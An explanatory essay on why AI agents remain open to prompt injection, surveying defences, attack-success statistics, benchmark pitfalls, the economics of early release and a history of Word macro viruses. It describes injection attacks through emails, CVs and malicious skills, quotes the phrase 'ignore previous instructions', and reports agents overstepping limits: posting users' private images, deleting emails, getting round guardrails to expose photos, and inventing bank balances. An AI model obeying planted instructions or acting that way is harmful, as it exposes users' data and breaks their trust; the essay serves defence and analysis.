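One data leak affected people who had not used an agent. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal training and testing systems, not in a consumer product, had posted ChatGPT users' private images to image-hosting sites in 53 instances. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. The links were not publicly listed, and OpenAI got the hosts to remove most of the images, but some were still online when *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported the leak.

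### Why has there been no mass loss?

A sceptic could fairly say that after four years of warnings about prompt injection, there are many demonstrations of it but hardly any victims. The documented losses are mostly small, and nearly all came from mistakes rather than attacks. If agents were as easy to attack as researchers say, criminals should have made a lot of money from them by now.

Small losses are easy to miss. Yue is a safety researcher at Meta, Robb reviews gadgets, and Lemkin is a well-known investor. All three posted on social media about what happened, and journalists noticed. Someone without an audience who loses a folder of family photos will probably complain only to the agent's maker, if at all.

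Thefts are harder to notice than mistakes. Robb found out about the mistake because a man was standing outside his house, but NebuSec's attack showed the user nothing. A victim whose tax documents turn up in a fraud six months later has little reason to suspect an agent. Even OpenAI, which has far better records than any user, said it could take months to fully investigate incidents involving its own agents. NebuSec's account does not establish whether anyone accessed Muse users' data before Meta made its repairs.

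It is hard to say how many incidents to expect, because nobody outside the companies knows how many messages agents read or how many mailboxes they can reach. Suppose that each of Muse's 3 million weekly users let it read 100 messages a week, and that attacks were as rare in email as Nakibly and Babo found them on GitHub. Muse would receive about 90 attacks a week. If 19% of them succeeded, as with the weakest model in their test, that would be about 17 a week, and fewer with a better model. These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way, but they show that a real problem could exist without making the news.

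Under-reporting is a much weaker explanation for the absence of reported mass losses. If attackers had emptied thousands of accounts through Muse, banks and mail providers would probably have spotted the pattern, and someone would have disclosed it. More likely, no such attack has happened.

The risk may also be smaller than researchers' demonstrations suggest. NebuSec's attack exploited several flaws and required a lot of skill. A criminal can more easily steal passwords with a fake login page, which can target anyone, including the great majority who have no agent. Some makers fix flaws within days of hearing about them. Most of the prompt injection researchers have found on the web is crude and aimed at programs that copy pages.

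Still, the quiet period has been short, since Muse had been available for less than three months at the start of December 2026. OpenClaw gained enough users to be worth attacking when it went viral, and within days criminals had filled its registry with malicious skills. A similar wave of attacks on a mass-market agent is plausible, though the companies that run those agents can update them for everyone at once, and OpenClaw's maintainers cannot.

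The harm lag for consumer agents has no starting date yet. Robb's and Yue's losses are too small to count as a first large loss, and PocketOS's loss doesn't count because it was a company using a developer tool.

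## Why has prompt injection not been fixed?

Nobody has found a reliable way to make a language model follow its owner's instructions while ignoring instructions in the other text it reads. Developers have defences that make attacks rarer or limit the damage, but most of these take away some of the convenience people wanted from an agent.

### Instructions and data

SQL injection, the database attack that gave prompt injection its name, has a solution, the parameterised query. To look up a customer by name, for example, the programmer sends the database a command with a gap for the name, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database determines what the command does before it fills the gap, so it treats the text as a name even if the text looks like a command.

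In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that language models cannot separate instructions from data the way databases can. A model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The user's request and a stranger's email are both part of that sequence. If a recruiter asks a model to score CVs and an applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, nothing inside the model marks that line as part of the CV rather than part of the recruiter's instructions.

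A "confused deputy" is a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. Security engineers can usually fix this flaw, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks designers should expect some attacks to succeed. If a system cannot tolerate any successful attacks, it may be a mistake to build it on a language model.

People also want agents to act on text that other people wrote. A parent might ask an agent to do whatever the school's email says about a trip, and an agent that ignored all instructions in emails couldn't help. By contrast, a database never needs to run a customer's name as a command. Even if a model could perfectly identify the source of each sentence, it would still have to judge which of other people's instructions the user would want it to follow.

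That same month, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and wrote that the problem would probably never be fully solved. It added that the nature of the problem makes it difficult to offer "deterministic security guarantees", which hold every time. Makers have not become more hopeful since. When Muse launched in September 2026, Sheasha (2026) wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that any agent of this kind will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads, however strong its model.

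### Training the model

The most direct defence is to train a model to ignore planted instructions, by showing it many attacks and rewarding it for sticking to the user's task. But it is hard to find attacks that nobody has thought of yet. For Atlas, OpenAI built an automated attacker, a language model that learned by trial and error which attacks worked. It could test an attack in a simulator, see the target agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker had an advantage.

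The automated attacker found ways to lead an agent towards a harmful result over tens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the Atlas model against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

Training protects people who know nothing about prompt injection, so it comes closer to a secure default than most alternatives. But it only makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions. An unfamiliar attack may still work, and the maker has to repeat the training as attackers adapt. Too much training could also make an agent refuse reasonable requests, such as the one about the school trip.

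More capable models are not automatically safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack, and with only 13 models, that link could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think that a maker's training methods matter more than a model's general ability. If so, makers can't rely on more capable models to solve the problem.

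### Filtering what the agent reads

Developers can also check text before or after it reaches the model. The crudest filters block known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against relying on them because attackers can rephrase an order in endless ways. Developers can also mark outside text as data. Microsoft found that this makes injection harder, though the model may still follow instructions inside the marked text.

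A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, can look for the meaning of an attack instead of its wording. Sheasha describes classifiers in Muse that run outside the area where the agent works and inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to spot prompt injection. But a classifier also has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to write something that fools both the classifier and the main model.

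When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can raise many false alarms for each real attack. Nakibly and Babo found about one attack on someone else's agent for every 3.3 million items they searched on GitHub. If attacks were as rare in email, a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each real attack. Blocking the flagged messages would lose people's mail, and warning about them would teach people to ignore the warnings. Makers therefore have a strong reason to set filters leniently, which lets more attacks through.

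### Asking the user

A confirmation request could stop the inbox theft described earlier. If the agent has to show its owner that it is about to email tax documents to an unfamiliar address, the owner will probably refuse. OpenAI asks people to check each request carefully, including whether the information is appropriate to share.

But this protection weakens with use. Someone who has approved fifty harmless actions will look less closely at the next one, or choose "always allow", as Robb did before selling the keyboard. OpenAI also tells people to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". The advice is sensible, but many people want an agent for exactly those requests.

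Asking users for approval also works badly when the harmful action resembles the agent's job. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the organisers chose actions related to the agent's existing task. Marking an email as read is a normal part of sorting mail, and few people would tolerate having to confirm it each time. But if the email contains a deadline, marking it as read can cause the user to miss that deadline.

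### Limiting what a misled agent can do

David C puts more weight on ordinary software that restricts an agent's actions regardless of what its model outputs. He quotes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to search your mailbox or send mail from your account, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email should not have that right either.

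The rule would stop the inbox theft even if the attacker completely fooled the model, but it would also stop the agent from answering the stranger's email, which is often the reason for having one. Dots follow a looser version of the rule when they read in the background, where all their tools are read-only.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. It uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program of steps to carry it out. The other extracts information from emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

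If a user asked for a summary of forty unread emails, the first model would write a program that fetches them, has the second model summarise them and shows the result. The attacker's email might fool the second model, but the program has no step for finding tax documents or sending mail, and the second model cannot add one.

The second model could still write a misleading summary, perhaps leaving out the email about the deadline. CaMeL also has trouble when the right steps depend on an email's contents, as with the school trip, and someone has to write the rules. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. People who use an agent every day would notice the difference, though it seems modest in exchange for a guarantee.

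Muse relies more on isolation. Sheasha explains that each user's virtual machine has two separate areas. The agent works in one, the "runtime cell", which has its own files and network connection and limited access to the operating system. Meta keeps the more sensitive data and the security programs in the other. The agent never receives the real credentials for the user's accounts.

In describing how it contains agents, Anthropic says the reason to hide credentials is that nobody can steal them from the area where the agent works if they never enter it. This holds whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or a model that finds an unexpected way to do its job. However, an agent can misuse an account without knowing its password, by requesting an action that the system then carries out with the real credentials.

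Meta tries to address this with Sentinel, which checks for an existing policy that allows an action before anything leaves the virtual machine and asks the user if it finds none, according to the technology site SiliconANGLE. Sentinel should therefore ask before the agent emails tax documents to an unfamiliar address. It may not ask if the user has already given the agent broad permission to send mail, because it can reliably enforce a permission but can't correct one that was unwise to give.

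The two areas also share one copy of Linux, so a serious flaw in Linux can break the separation between them, as NebuSec's attack showed. Sheasha announced rewards of up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user, so Meta evidently expects more successful attacks.

### How often attacks succeed

The best public evidence on how well models resist attacks is still the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. Contestants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000 in prizes. About 3% of their attempts succeeded, including some against every model.

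Some features of the competition made attacks easier than they would be in real life. Contestants knew the conversation and the target action, and they attacked models in simulated settings without the surrounding protections of a product like Muse. Most models also ran with "thinking" turned off, so they did not reason step by step before acting. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2 in both modes, 35% worked without thinking and 30% worked with it.

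Other features made the rates look lower. An attack usually had to stay hidden from the user to count, although someone whose agent has emailed their tax documents to a thief gains little from being told afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final reply met the judges' requirements in about half of those cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose headline rate was 0.5%, the corresponding figures work out at about 2% of attempts and a quarter of those cases.

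The rates also count every draft, including those never submitted for judging. Contestants could try an attack, read the reply and revise the attack before submitting it. About 13% of the 67,634 attempts they submitted succeeded. Real attackers can also practise on their own accounts and discard bad drafts before sending anything to a victim.

The success rate also varied by type of task. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents using tools for things like shopping, finance and home automation, 3.1% against agents operating a screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. Consumer agents mostly do the first two kinds of work, so low rates for coding agents are little evidence that consumer agents are secure.

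One general attack template worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Contestants found only a few attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, but those attacks also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker who beats the strongest model can often reuse the same attack against weaker ones.

### What happens when attackers keep trying

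A low success rate is less comforting if an attacker can try many times. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each prompt injection attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a hundred attempts have about a 39% chance of producing at least one success, and a thousand have more than a 99% chance. If the chance per attempt falls to 0.05%, a hundred attempts have about a 5% chance, but a thousand again have about a 39% chance. An attacker can therefore offset a tenfold improvement in the model by sending ten times as many messages.

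Real attempts are not independent. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent operated a graphical screen without extra safeguards. If every attempt had that same chance, the probability of at least one success would have reached about 79% after eight attempts. In the test, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. The 17.8% must be an average of some situations in which the agent fails easily and others in which it hardly ever fails.

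Anthropic's safeguards brought the rate after 200 attempts down to 57.1%, which still gives a persistent attacker better than even odds. The rates without and with safeguards match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have covered only 14 situations. In a restricted coding setting, none of 200 attempts worked against the same model. An attack success rate therefore means little without the setting and the number of attempts.

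The lack of independence can also help attackers. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% is the share of all contestants' attempts that succeeded, including failed drafts. Once an attacker has a working attack, the chance that it works on the next person's agent could be closer to 50%, at least until the agent's maker notices and blocks it.

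Ordinary browsing is much safer than the formula might suggest, because n counts attacks and most pages contain none. Khodayari and colleagues found known injection phrases at about one in 100,000 web addresses. Someone whose agent visits 100 random pages therefore has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of encountering one. If the agent obeyed such text 0.5% of the time, the chance of it doing so during those visits would be about 1 in 200,000, and most of that text is harmless. The risk is higher for someone who is specifically targeted, since anyone with their email address can send them a hundred malicious messages.

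### Are newer models safer?

Newer models seem to resist prompt injection better, though the improvement is uneven. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. But on Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use, it scored between two earlier Anthropic models.

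Indirect injection was much harder to stop than direct injection in OpenAI's tests. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from the company's automated attacker, GPT-Red, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, a rate about 75 times as high. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and do not measure the chance of a real theft.

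*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports results that put GPT-6 Sol's failure rate against indirect attacks at 2.87%. If OpenAI used the same tests for both generations, Sol's failure rate fell by about a quarter, but the smaller Luna model's rose from 2.94% to 4.20%, so people using a cheaper model may have become less safe. However, the tests may well have changed between August and October.

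Google's Gemini 4 Carbon may be harder to attack. The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to have recorded a successful attack on that model. PromptArmor has an interest in advertising a difficult test, but if it is right, anyone who had looked only at the other benchmarks would have concluded that nobody could attack the model.

### Why a perfect score can mislead

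Most tests run a fixed set of attacks. A defence can do very well on them because its designers have seen similar attacks, but a real attacker will try something else. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design or adjust the attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The earlier results may still have been honest, because the designers had tested their defences against attacks that already existed.

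Commercial products can show the same gap. In August 2026 an outside firm tested a coding agent and measured a 0% attack success rate, but an independent researcher then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

A small sample can't establish the true rate, and an attack that one expert spent days preparing will be rare in practice. But the result does show that 0% didn't mean the agent was safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, "does not establish reliability across settings".

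Fixed tests are still useful for catching known attacks that have started working again after an update. Competitions with prizes are better for estimating what a determined attacker could do, because the contestants can adapt. But they are expensive, and their results go out of date whenever a maker releases a new model. Dziemian and colleagues plan to run theirs every quarter to keep the results current.

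### Preventing damage by mistake

Many of these defences would do nothing for a user like Yue, whose agent deleted emails without any attacker being involved.

Narrow permissions, such as access to mail without the power to delete it, limit the harm an agent can do, whatever the cause. But the owner must then delete mail themselves, or grant the permission for a short time and remember to withdraw it. Many services also offer only broad permissions, so the agent's maker has to add narrower limits.

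If an agent needs to delete things, the service can make deletion reversible. It can move files to a bin for a month, keep earlier versions of documents, and delay any request to erase a whole account. The owner can then decide whether the agent made a mistake once the damage is visible, so the software doesn't have to detect it. Keeping deleted material takes up storage, and it can frustrate someone who wanted a file gone.

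Backups can restore data that an undo button cannot, such as a set of records that an agent has corrupted over several weeks. They have to be stored where the agent cannot reach them, which PocketOS's were not.

Undo and backups help much less with data leaks. A service can hold outgoing mail for a minute so the owner can cancel it, but once a stranger has read a tax return, restoring the original file does not help. The safest way to protect private information is to keep it away from agents that do not need it.

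## Why do companies release agents, and people install them, before they are secure?

A company that launches an agent early wins customers, while other people bear most of the losses if the agent goes wrong. Users get help right away but find the danger hard to judge. Companies and users can each act sensibly and still produce a bad result overall. However, releasing an agent early can be the right choice even when some losses are certain.

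### The rewards for being early

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad engineering does. Software is often worth more when many other people use it. The first copy costs a lot to make, later copies cost almost nothing, and switching is expensive for customers. Such markets tend to produce dominant firms, so companies have an incentive to enter early. Anderson summed up the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considered it perfectly rational in many of these markets.

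Agents fit this description fairly well, although one person's agent does not become much more useful when a neighbour gets one. Other companies have more reason to build connections for the agents with the most users, and someone who has spent months connecting accounts and explaining their preferences won't want to start again with a rival.

Software makers also need outside developers. Anderson thought this explained the weak security of Windows 95, since strict controls would have made it harder to write the applications that attracted customers to Windows. Similarly, an OpenClaw skill is easier to write if it can use everything on the owner's computer.

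Anderson expected trouble wherever the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. This applies to users as well as makers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's point that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers but not even $1 to stop criminals using those computers to attack Amazon. An agent's owner may likewise give little thought to the risk to their contacts.

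### Quality that buyers cannot see

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers cannot tell them apart. In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price. Once buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to $1,000. The good cars stay unsold, even though buyers would have paid $3,000 for one they knew was good.

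A new user can see within minutes whether an agent books the right flight, but not whether an attacker could take it over with hidden text in an email. Meta stressed safety and privacy when it launched Muse, as Ortutay reported, but a company with a badly protected agent could have said much the same. A company that spends an extra year on security may therefore have little to show customers for it.

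Independent testing could help, depending on who pays for it. Anderson compares two official schemes for evaluating secure products. The American government ran the first, the Orange Book, and tested products that it would rely on itself. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories to do the testing, which gave them a reason to choose the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. Buyers of agents have a similar problem, because much of the published evidence on attack success rates comes from the companies that make the agents.

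Still, companies have neglected security less than the theory predicts. Meta offers up to $300,000 for a report of a flaw in Muse, according to Sheasha, and Anthropic has published test results that make its own models look bad. Large companies expect to be selling products for years, and a scandal could cost them a lot of sales, but concern for reputation protects users only from failures that somebody notices.

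### Why users ignore advice

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that people often act rationally when they ignore security advice, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than a second a day to follow wastes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

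If 17 attacks a week succeed among Muse's 3 million weekly users, as roughly estimated earlier, each user has about a 1 in 3,400 chance of being a victim in a year. If each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is about 11 seconds per user per year. Checking confirmation requests for five seconds a day takes about 30 minutes a year. Even if attacks were a hundred times as common, the checking would take more time than it saved.

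This leaves out some good reasons to check. Ten hours is a poor measure of the harm when someone's savings account is emptied or a stranger comes to their home. Checking also catches the agent's own mistakes, which have caused nearly all the documented losses, and it protects the user's contacts. But makers who rely on confirmation requests are asking millions of people to do work that rarely benefits any one of them, so, unsurprisingly, many choose "always allow".

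### A model of early release

A simple model can show when these incentives lead to a bad result. Suppose a maker can release an agent now or wait until it is safer. Releasing now is worth G to the maker and B to users, but it causes losses L that waiting would have avoided. The maker bears a share s of those losses, for example through refunds, lawsuits or lost customers, and other people bear the rest.

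The maker releases the agent if:

sL < G

Early release benefits society as a whole if:

L < G + B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing an agent gains its maker 100 (G) and everyone else 150 (B), but causes losses of 400 (L), of which the maker bears 5% (s). The maker expects to gain 100 and lose 20, so it releases the agent. Society gains 250 and loses 400, so waiting would have been better by 150.

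Users may install the agent even if they fully understand the risk. Suppose they bear 30% of the losses and outsiders, such as their contacts, bear 65%. Users then gain 150 and lose 120, so installing is still worthwhile for them. The outsiders lose 260 and have no say in the decision. If users bore most of the losses, they would have reason to refuse, but only if they could tell how large L was.

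Full liability can prevent releases that would benefit society overall, because the maker pays for all the losses but receives only part of the benefits. Suppose L = 200 and s = 100%, with the same G and B. The maker would pay 200 to gain 100, so it would wait. But releasing would have given society 250 in benefits and 200 in losses, a net gain of 50.

In this example, a share of 40% leads to the better choice in both cases:

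| Added losses (L) | Maker's share (s) | Maker pays (sL) | Maker's choice | Effect of release on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | 20 | Release | −150 |
| 400 | 40% | 160 | Wait | −150 |
| 200 | 100% | 200 | Wait | +50 |
| 200 | 40% | 80 | Release | +50 |

The 40% is G / (G + B), the maker's share of the total benefit. A court could not calculate it for a real product, because nobody knows B. The overshoot also shrinks if the maker can charge users most of what the agent is worth to them, since much of B then becomes part of G. An expensive subscription comes closer to this than a free app does.

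### Muse

Meta had planned to release Muse earlier but delayed it in April 2026 to make it more secure, as Paul reported in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (2026). Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the extra work had let Muse "cross the threshold" of the company's minimum requirements for safety, security and privacy. Meta would have had little reason to delay the release for months if it had expected to bear none of the losses.

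Employees were still reporting serious failures in the week of the launch. When someone asked an agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it got around its guardrails and exposed that person's private iCloud photos. Other posts described Muse uploading sensitive information without permission. An employee who asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. Shah told Paul that it was "impossible to say that there is never going to be a mistake".

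Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) later described employees receiving messages about orders they had not placed and a childcare request they had not made. One employee was chatting with Muse about the weather and tides for fishing when it added the balances of two bank accounts. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the figures belonged to someone else.

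The details in Muse's messages were probably invented. Ma reported in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (2026) that a member of Meta's superintelligence team told colleagues Muse appeared to be making things up because of built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions. That would be much better than a leak, but it would also mean that a feature meant to keep people using the product was frightening them with false news about their money. Muse is central to Meta's plan to earn billions of dollars from AI, so the company has a strong reason to want features that keep people using it.

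Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she did not recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague then found that Muse had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default. Meta's spokesperson said that users must opt in to this, and that employees have different versions of Muse from the public. That difference could explain the disagreement.

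Employee testing is meant to find problems like these, and Ma quotes Meta saying so. Meta also learned much more about L from the testing than any customer knew. It judged the product ready, and outsiders cannot check whether that judgment was right.

### OpenClaw and Microsoft

OpenClaw made a similar choice with much less money at stake. When it announced version 2.0, OpenClaw said it had cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup, so that newcomers could start talking to their agent sooner. The developers took longer than usual over this update. After 106 releases in 230 days, they went nearly seven weeks without one to make sure it worked for new and existing users.

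OpenClaw's sandbox stayed off by default. The project's documentation describes the standard setup as a personal assistant for "one trusted operator", with commands running on the host computer without asking for approval. A programmer who understands the risk may reasonably prefer this, but easier installation attracts people who don't understand the risk. One of OpenClaw's maintainers had warned such people not to use it.

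The project says it is not selling anything, so its G is mostly users, contributors and attention. The update had 933 contributors, 569 of them new. OpenClaw also had competitors. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* described what OpenClaw does as "ubiquitous" by then and the new version as an attempt to reverse its decline. The project's share of the losses is close to zero because it gives the software away under a licence that disclaims liability.

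A company can consider a product dangerous and still not want to be left out. In February 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared the security risk of OpenClaw to a virus. By May, the company was testing ClawPilot, a desktop environment based on OpenClaw, among its own staff. Because the test is internal and Microsoft can add its own protections, it conflicts less with Nadella's warning than a public release would.

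Competition raises G when rivals are about to release agents, because a company that waits may lose customers for good. It may also lower L, because customers who cannot get one company's agent may install another that is just as unsafe, in which case waiting avoids few losses. Each company can then truthfully say that waiting alone would achieve little, even if everyone would be better off if all the companies waited.

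### When nothing goes wrong

Makers and users can also come to underestimate L. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in December 2025, applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of "normalization of deviance" to AI. This is when an organisation repeatedly breaks a safety rule without consequences and comes to treat the breach as normal.

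Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The joints in the shuttle's booster rockets did not behave as designed, but flights kept returning safely. NASA compared each new result with what it had accepted the last time, instead of with the original standard from 1977. Its idea of what was acceptable shifted a little each time, until a joint failed in January 1986 and all seven people on board died.

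Rehberger worries that people are coming to rely on the output of language models in the same gradual way, although the models remain unreliable. A company relaxes a check, nothing goes wrong, and the relaxed check becomes the standard. Willison, who recommended the essay, had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection unless it caused losses big enough to make headlines.

Yue's deleted emails are a small example, since an earlier test had gone without trouble. Krebs on Security (2026) admitted to some schadenfreude and thought the episode fit Meta's "move fast and break things" approach. But Yue works on AI safety, so ordinary users are unlikely to do better.

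A run of good results is weaker evidence of an agent's safety than it feels. If an agent does something seriously wrong in one of every 1,000 tasks, about 90% of people who give it 100 tasks will see no such failure, and their experience will be the same as if the agent were perfectly safe. Past success is even weaker evidence that an agent is safe from attacks, because criminals may well ignore it until it has enough users to make stealing from them worthwhile.

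Growing confidence in a product is reasonable after years of uneventful use, if conditions stay the same and failures would have been noticed. One safeguard against drift is to decide in advance what result would stop a release. Meta's threshold may have worked this way, but only if it stayed the same between April and September, which outsiders can't know.

### The case for releasing early

Agents have real benefits, which people who worry about security can overlook. Paul reported that one Meta employee found Muse so useful for arranging travel that they called it "the third participant" on their three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Kovetz, the security expert who would not give an agent access to his accounts, believes companies rushed agents to market, but he told CBS News that he "would love to get that kind of help".

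Small benefits add up across millions of people. If each of Muse's 3 million weekly users saves half an hour a week and values an hour at $15, the total benefit is $22.5 million a week. If a serious failure costs $1,000 on average, it would take 22,500 failures a week, or one for every 133 users, to cancel out that benefit. These figures are guesses too, but the documented losses are far below that level, and under-reporting would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

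It is also unclear what makers should wait for, because prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Delaying a release by a year would prevent only the losses that the year's security work could stop. In the meantime, users would go without the benefits, and some would turn to less secure agents. Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw but gave each user an isolated machine, so people who chose Muse over OpenClaw were probably safer, though most of Muse's users would never have installed OpenClaw.

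Developers also learn things from early release that they can't learn in a laboratory. In an article by Goldman (2026), the researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer welcomed the chance to learn from OpenClaw before businesses tried anything similar, because AI systems "can fail in ways we can't even imagine". Meta opened its bug bounty to everyone on the day it launched Muse, and outside researchers soon found serious flaws that months of internal testing had missed.

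But finding many flaws does not mean finding the one an attacker will use. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each so obscure that it takes a billion hours of testing on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with ten million hours finds thousands, but probably not that one. (Anderson puts the defender's chance of having found it at 10% after a year. His assumptions actually give about 1%, which makes his point stronger.)

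This kind of learning doesn't require ten million accounts either. Shea-Blymyer was talking about hobbyists, and suggested that the average user might want to stay away from OpenClaw. NebuSec could have found the flaws it found in Muse during a trial with a few thousand volunteers. A small trial would reveal less about criminals, but it would put far fewer people at risk while makers fixed the flaws that researchers can find.

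The weakest part of the case for early release is its reliance on average losses. Millions of people use the same agent, so one flaw could hurt many of them at once. If one attack cost a million Muse users $1,000 each, the loss would be $1 billion, or about 44 weeks of the benefits estimated above. A few months without such an attack would not rule one out. Early release is therefore much easier to defend for an agent with narrow permissions and reversible actions than for one that can empty a mailbox or a bank account.

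## How long did it take to control macro viruses?

Microsoft took about 27 years to block macros by default in documents from the internet. A macro is a small program that automates work inside a larger one, such as adding a letterhead to every new letter. Microsoft Word can save macros in the same file as the text, so someone who sends a document can send a program with it.

People open a document to read it, just as they ask an agent to read a web page, and either can contain an outsider's instructions. But macros should have been much easier to control than instructions in a web page. Word keeps macros in a separate part of the file, so it can show the text without running them, whereas a language model receives everything as one sequence.

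### Concept

The first Word macro virus to spread widely, Concept, appeared in August 1995. Sarah Gordon analysed it for Virus Bulletin (1995), a trade journal. By default, when Word opened a document, it ran any macro named AutoOpen without asking the user. Concept used this to copy itself into the template for new documents, and then into files the user saved with "Save As".

Gordon wrote that Word "has no concept of privilege", so a macro from a stranger's document could permanently change how the program worked. The Concept virus did little damage. Its PayLoad macro contained only a remark that this was enough to prove the virus writer's point. According to an editorial in the same issue, people had described macro viruses years earlier, for the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3.

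A Microsoft manager called Concept "a wake-up call" in The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*. Microsoft had accidentally sent the virus to hardware makers on a CD-ROM. It planned a temporary fix and said less than 0.5% of Word users who called for help reported the virus. Virus Bulletin reported that a British company then shipped infected documents on another CD-ROM to more than 5,500 Windows users.

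By July 1996 Concept topped Virus Bulletin's table of reported viruses, with 44 incidents, or 14.2% of the total (Virus Bulletin (1996) did not report how many computers were involved). CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, pointed out in *CRITICAL Information Concerning Winword Macro Viruses* that documents move around an organisation much more than programs do, as different people write and edit them, which made them an ideal carrier.

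### Scanners and warnings

Microsoft had not published the details of Word's file format, so antivirus researchers had to work out where a document kept its macros before they could check them. *In the Beginning was the Word* (Krukov, 1996) reports that by November 1996 many scanners could clean Word files, but there was still no standard way to clean Excel spreadsheets.

Even after scanners improved, most could not find a virus until someone had identified it, as GAO's *Information Security* (1999) explained. (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the American government for Congress.) That limitation was tolerable while viruses travelled on disks and took months to spread, but much less so once they could send themselves by email.

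Microsoft responded with a warning, which Word 97 showed by default when a document contained macros. Users could then enable or disable the macros. The warning, quoted in Microsoft's *WD97*, advised people to enable macros if they were "sure this document is from a trusted source". Until users installed a patch described in Microsoft's *Security Bulletin*, macros could bypass the warning if they were in a document's template rather than in the document itself.

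### Melissa

On 26 March 1999 David Smith, a programmer in New Jersey, posted a Word document infected with the Melissa virus to an internet discussion group. If a reader opened it and let the macro run, Melissa emailed the document to the first 50 addresses in the reader's address book in Outlook, Microsoft's mail program. The message began "Here is that document you asked for".

By the following Monday, Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers at over 300 organisations, according to figures GAO took from the CERT Coordination Center, which tracked computer attacks. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. New versions soon got past software that companies had set up to catch the original.

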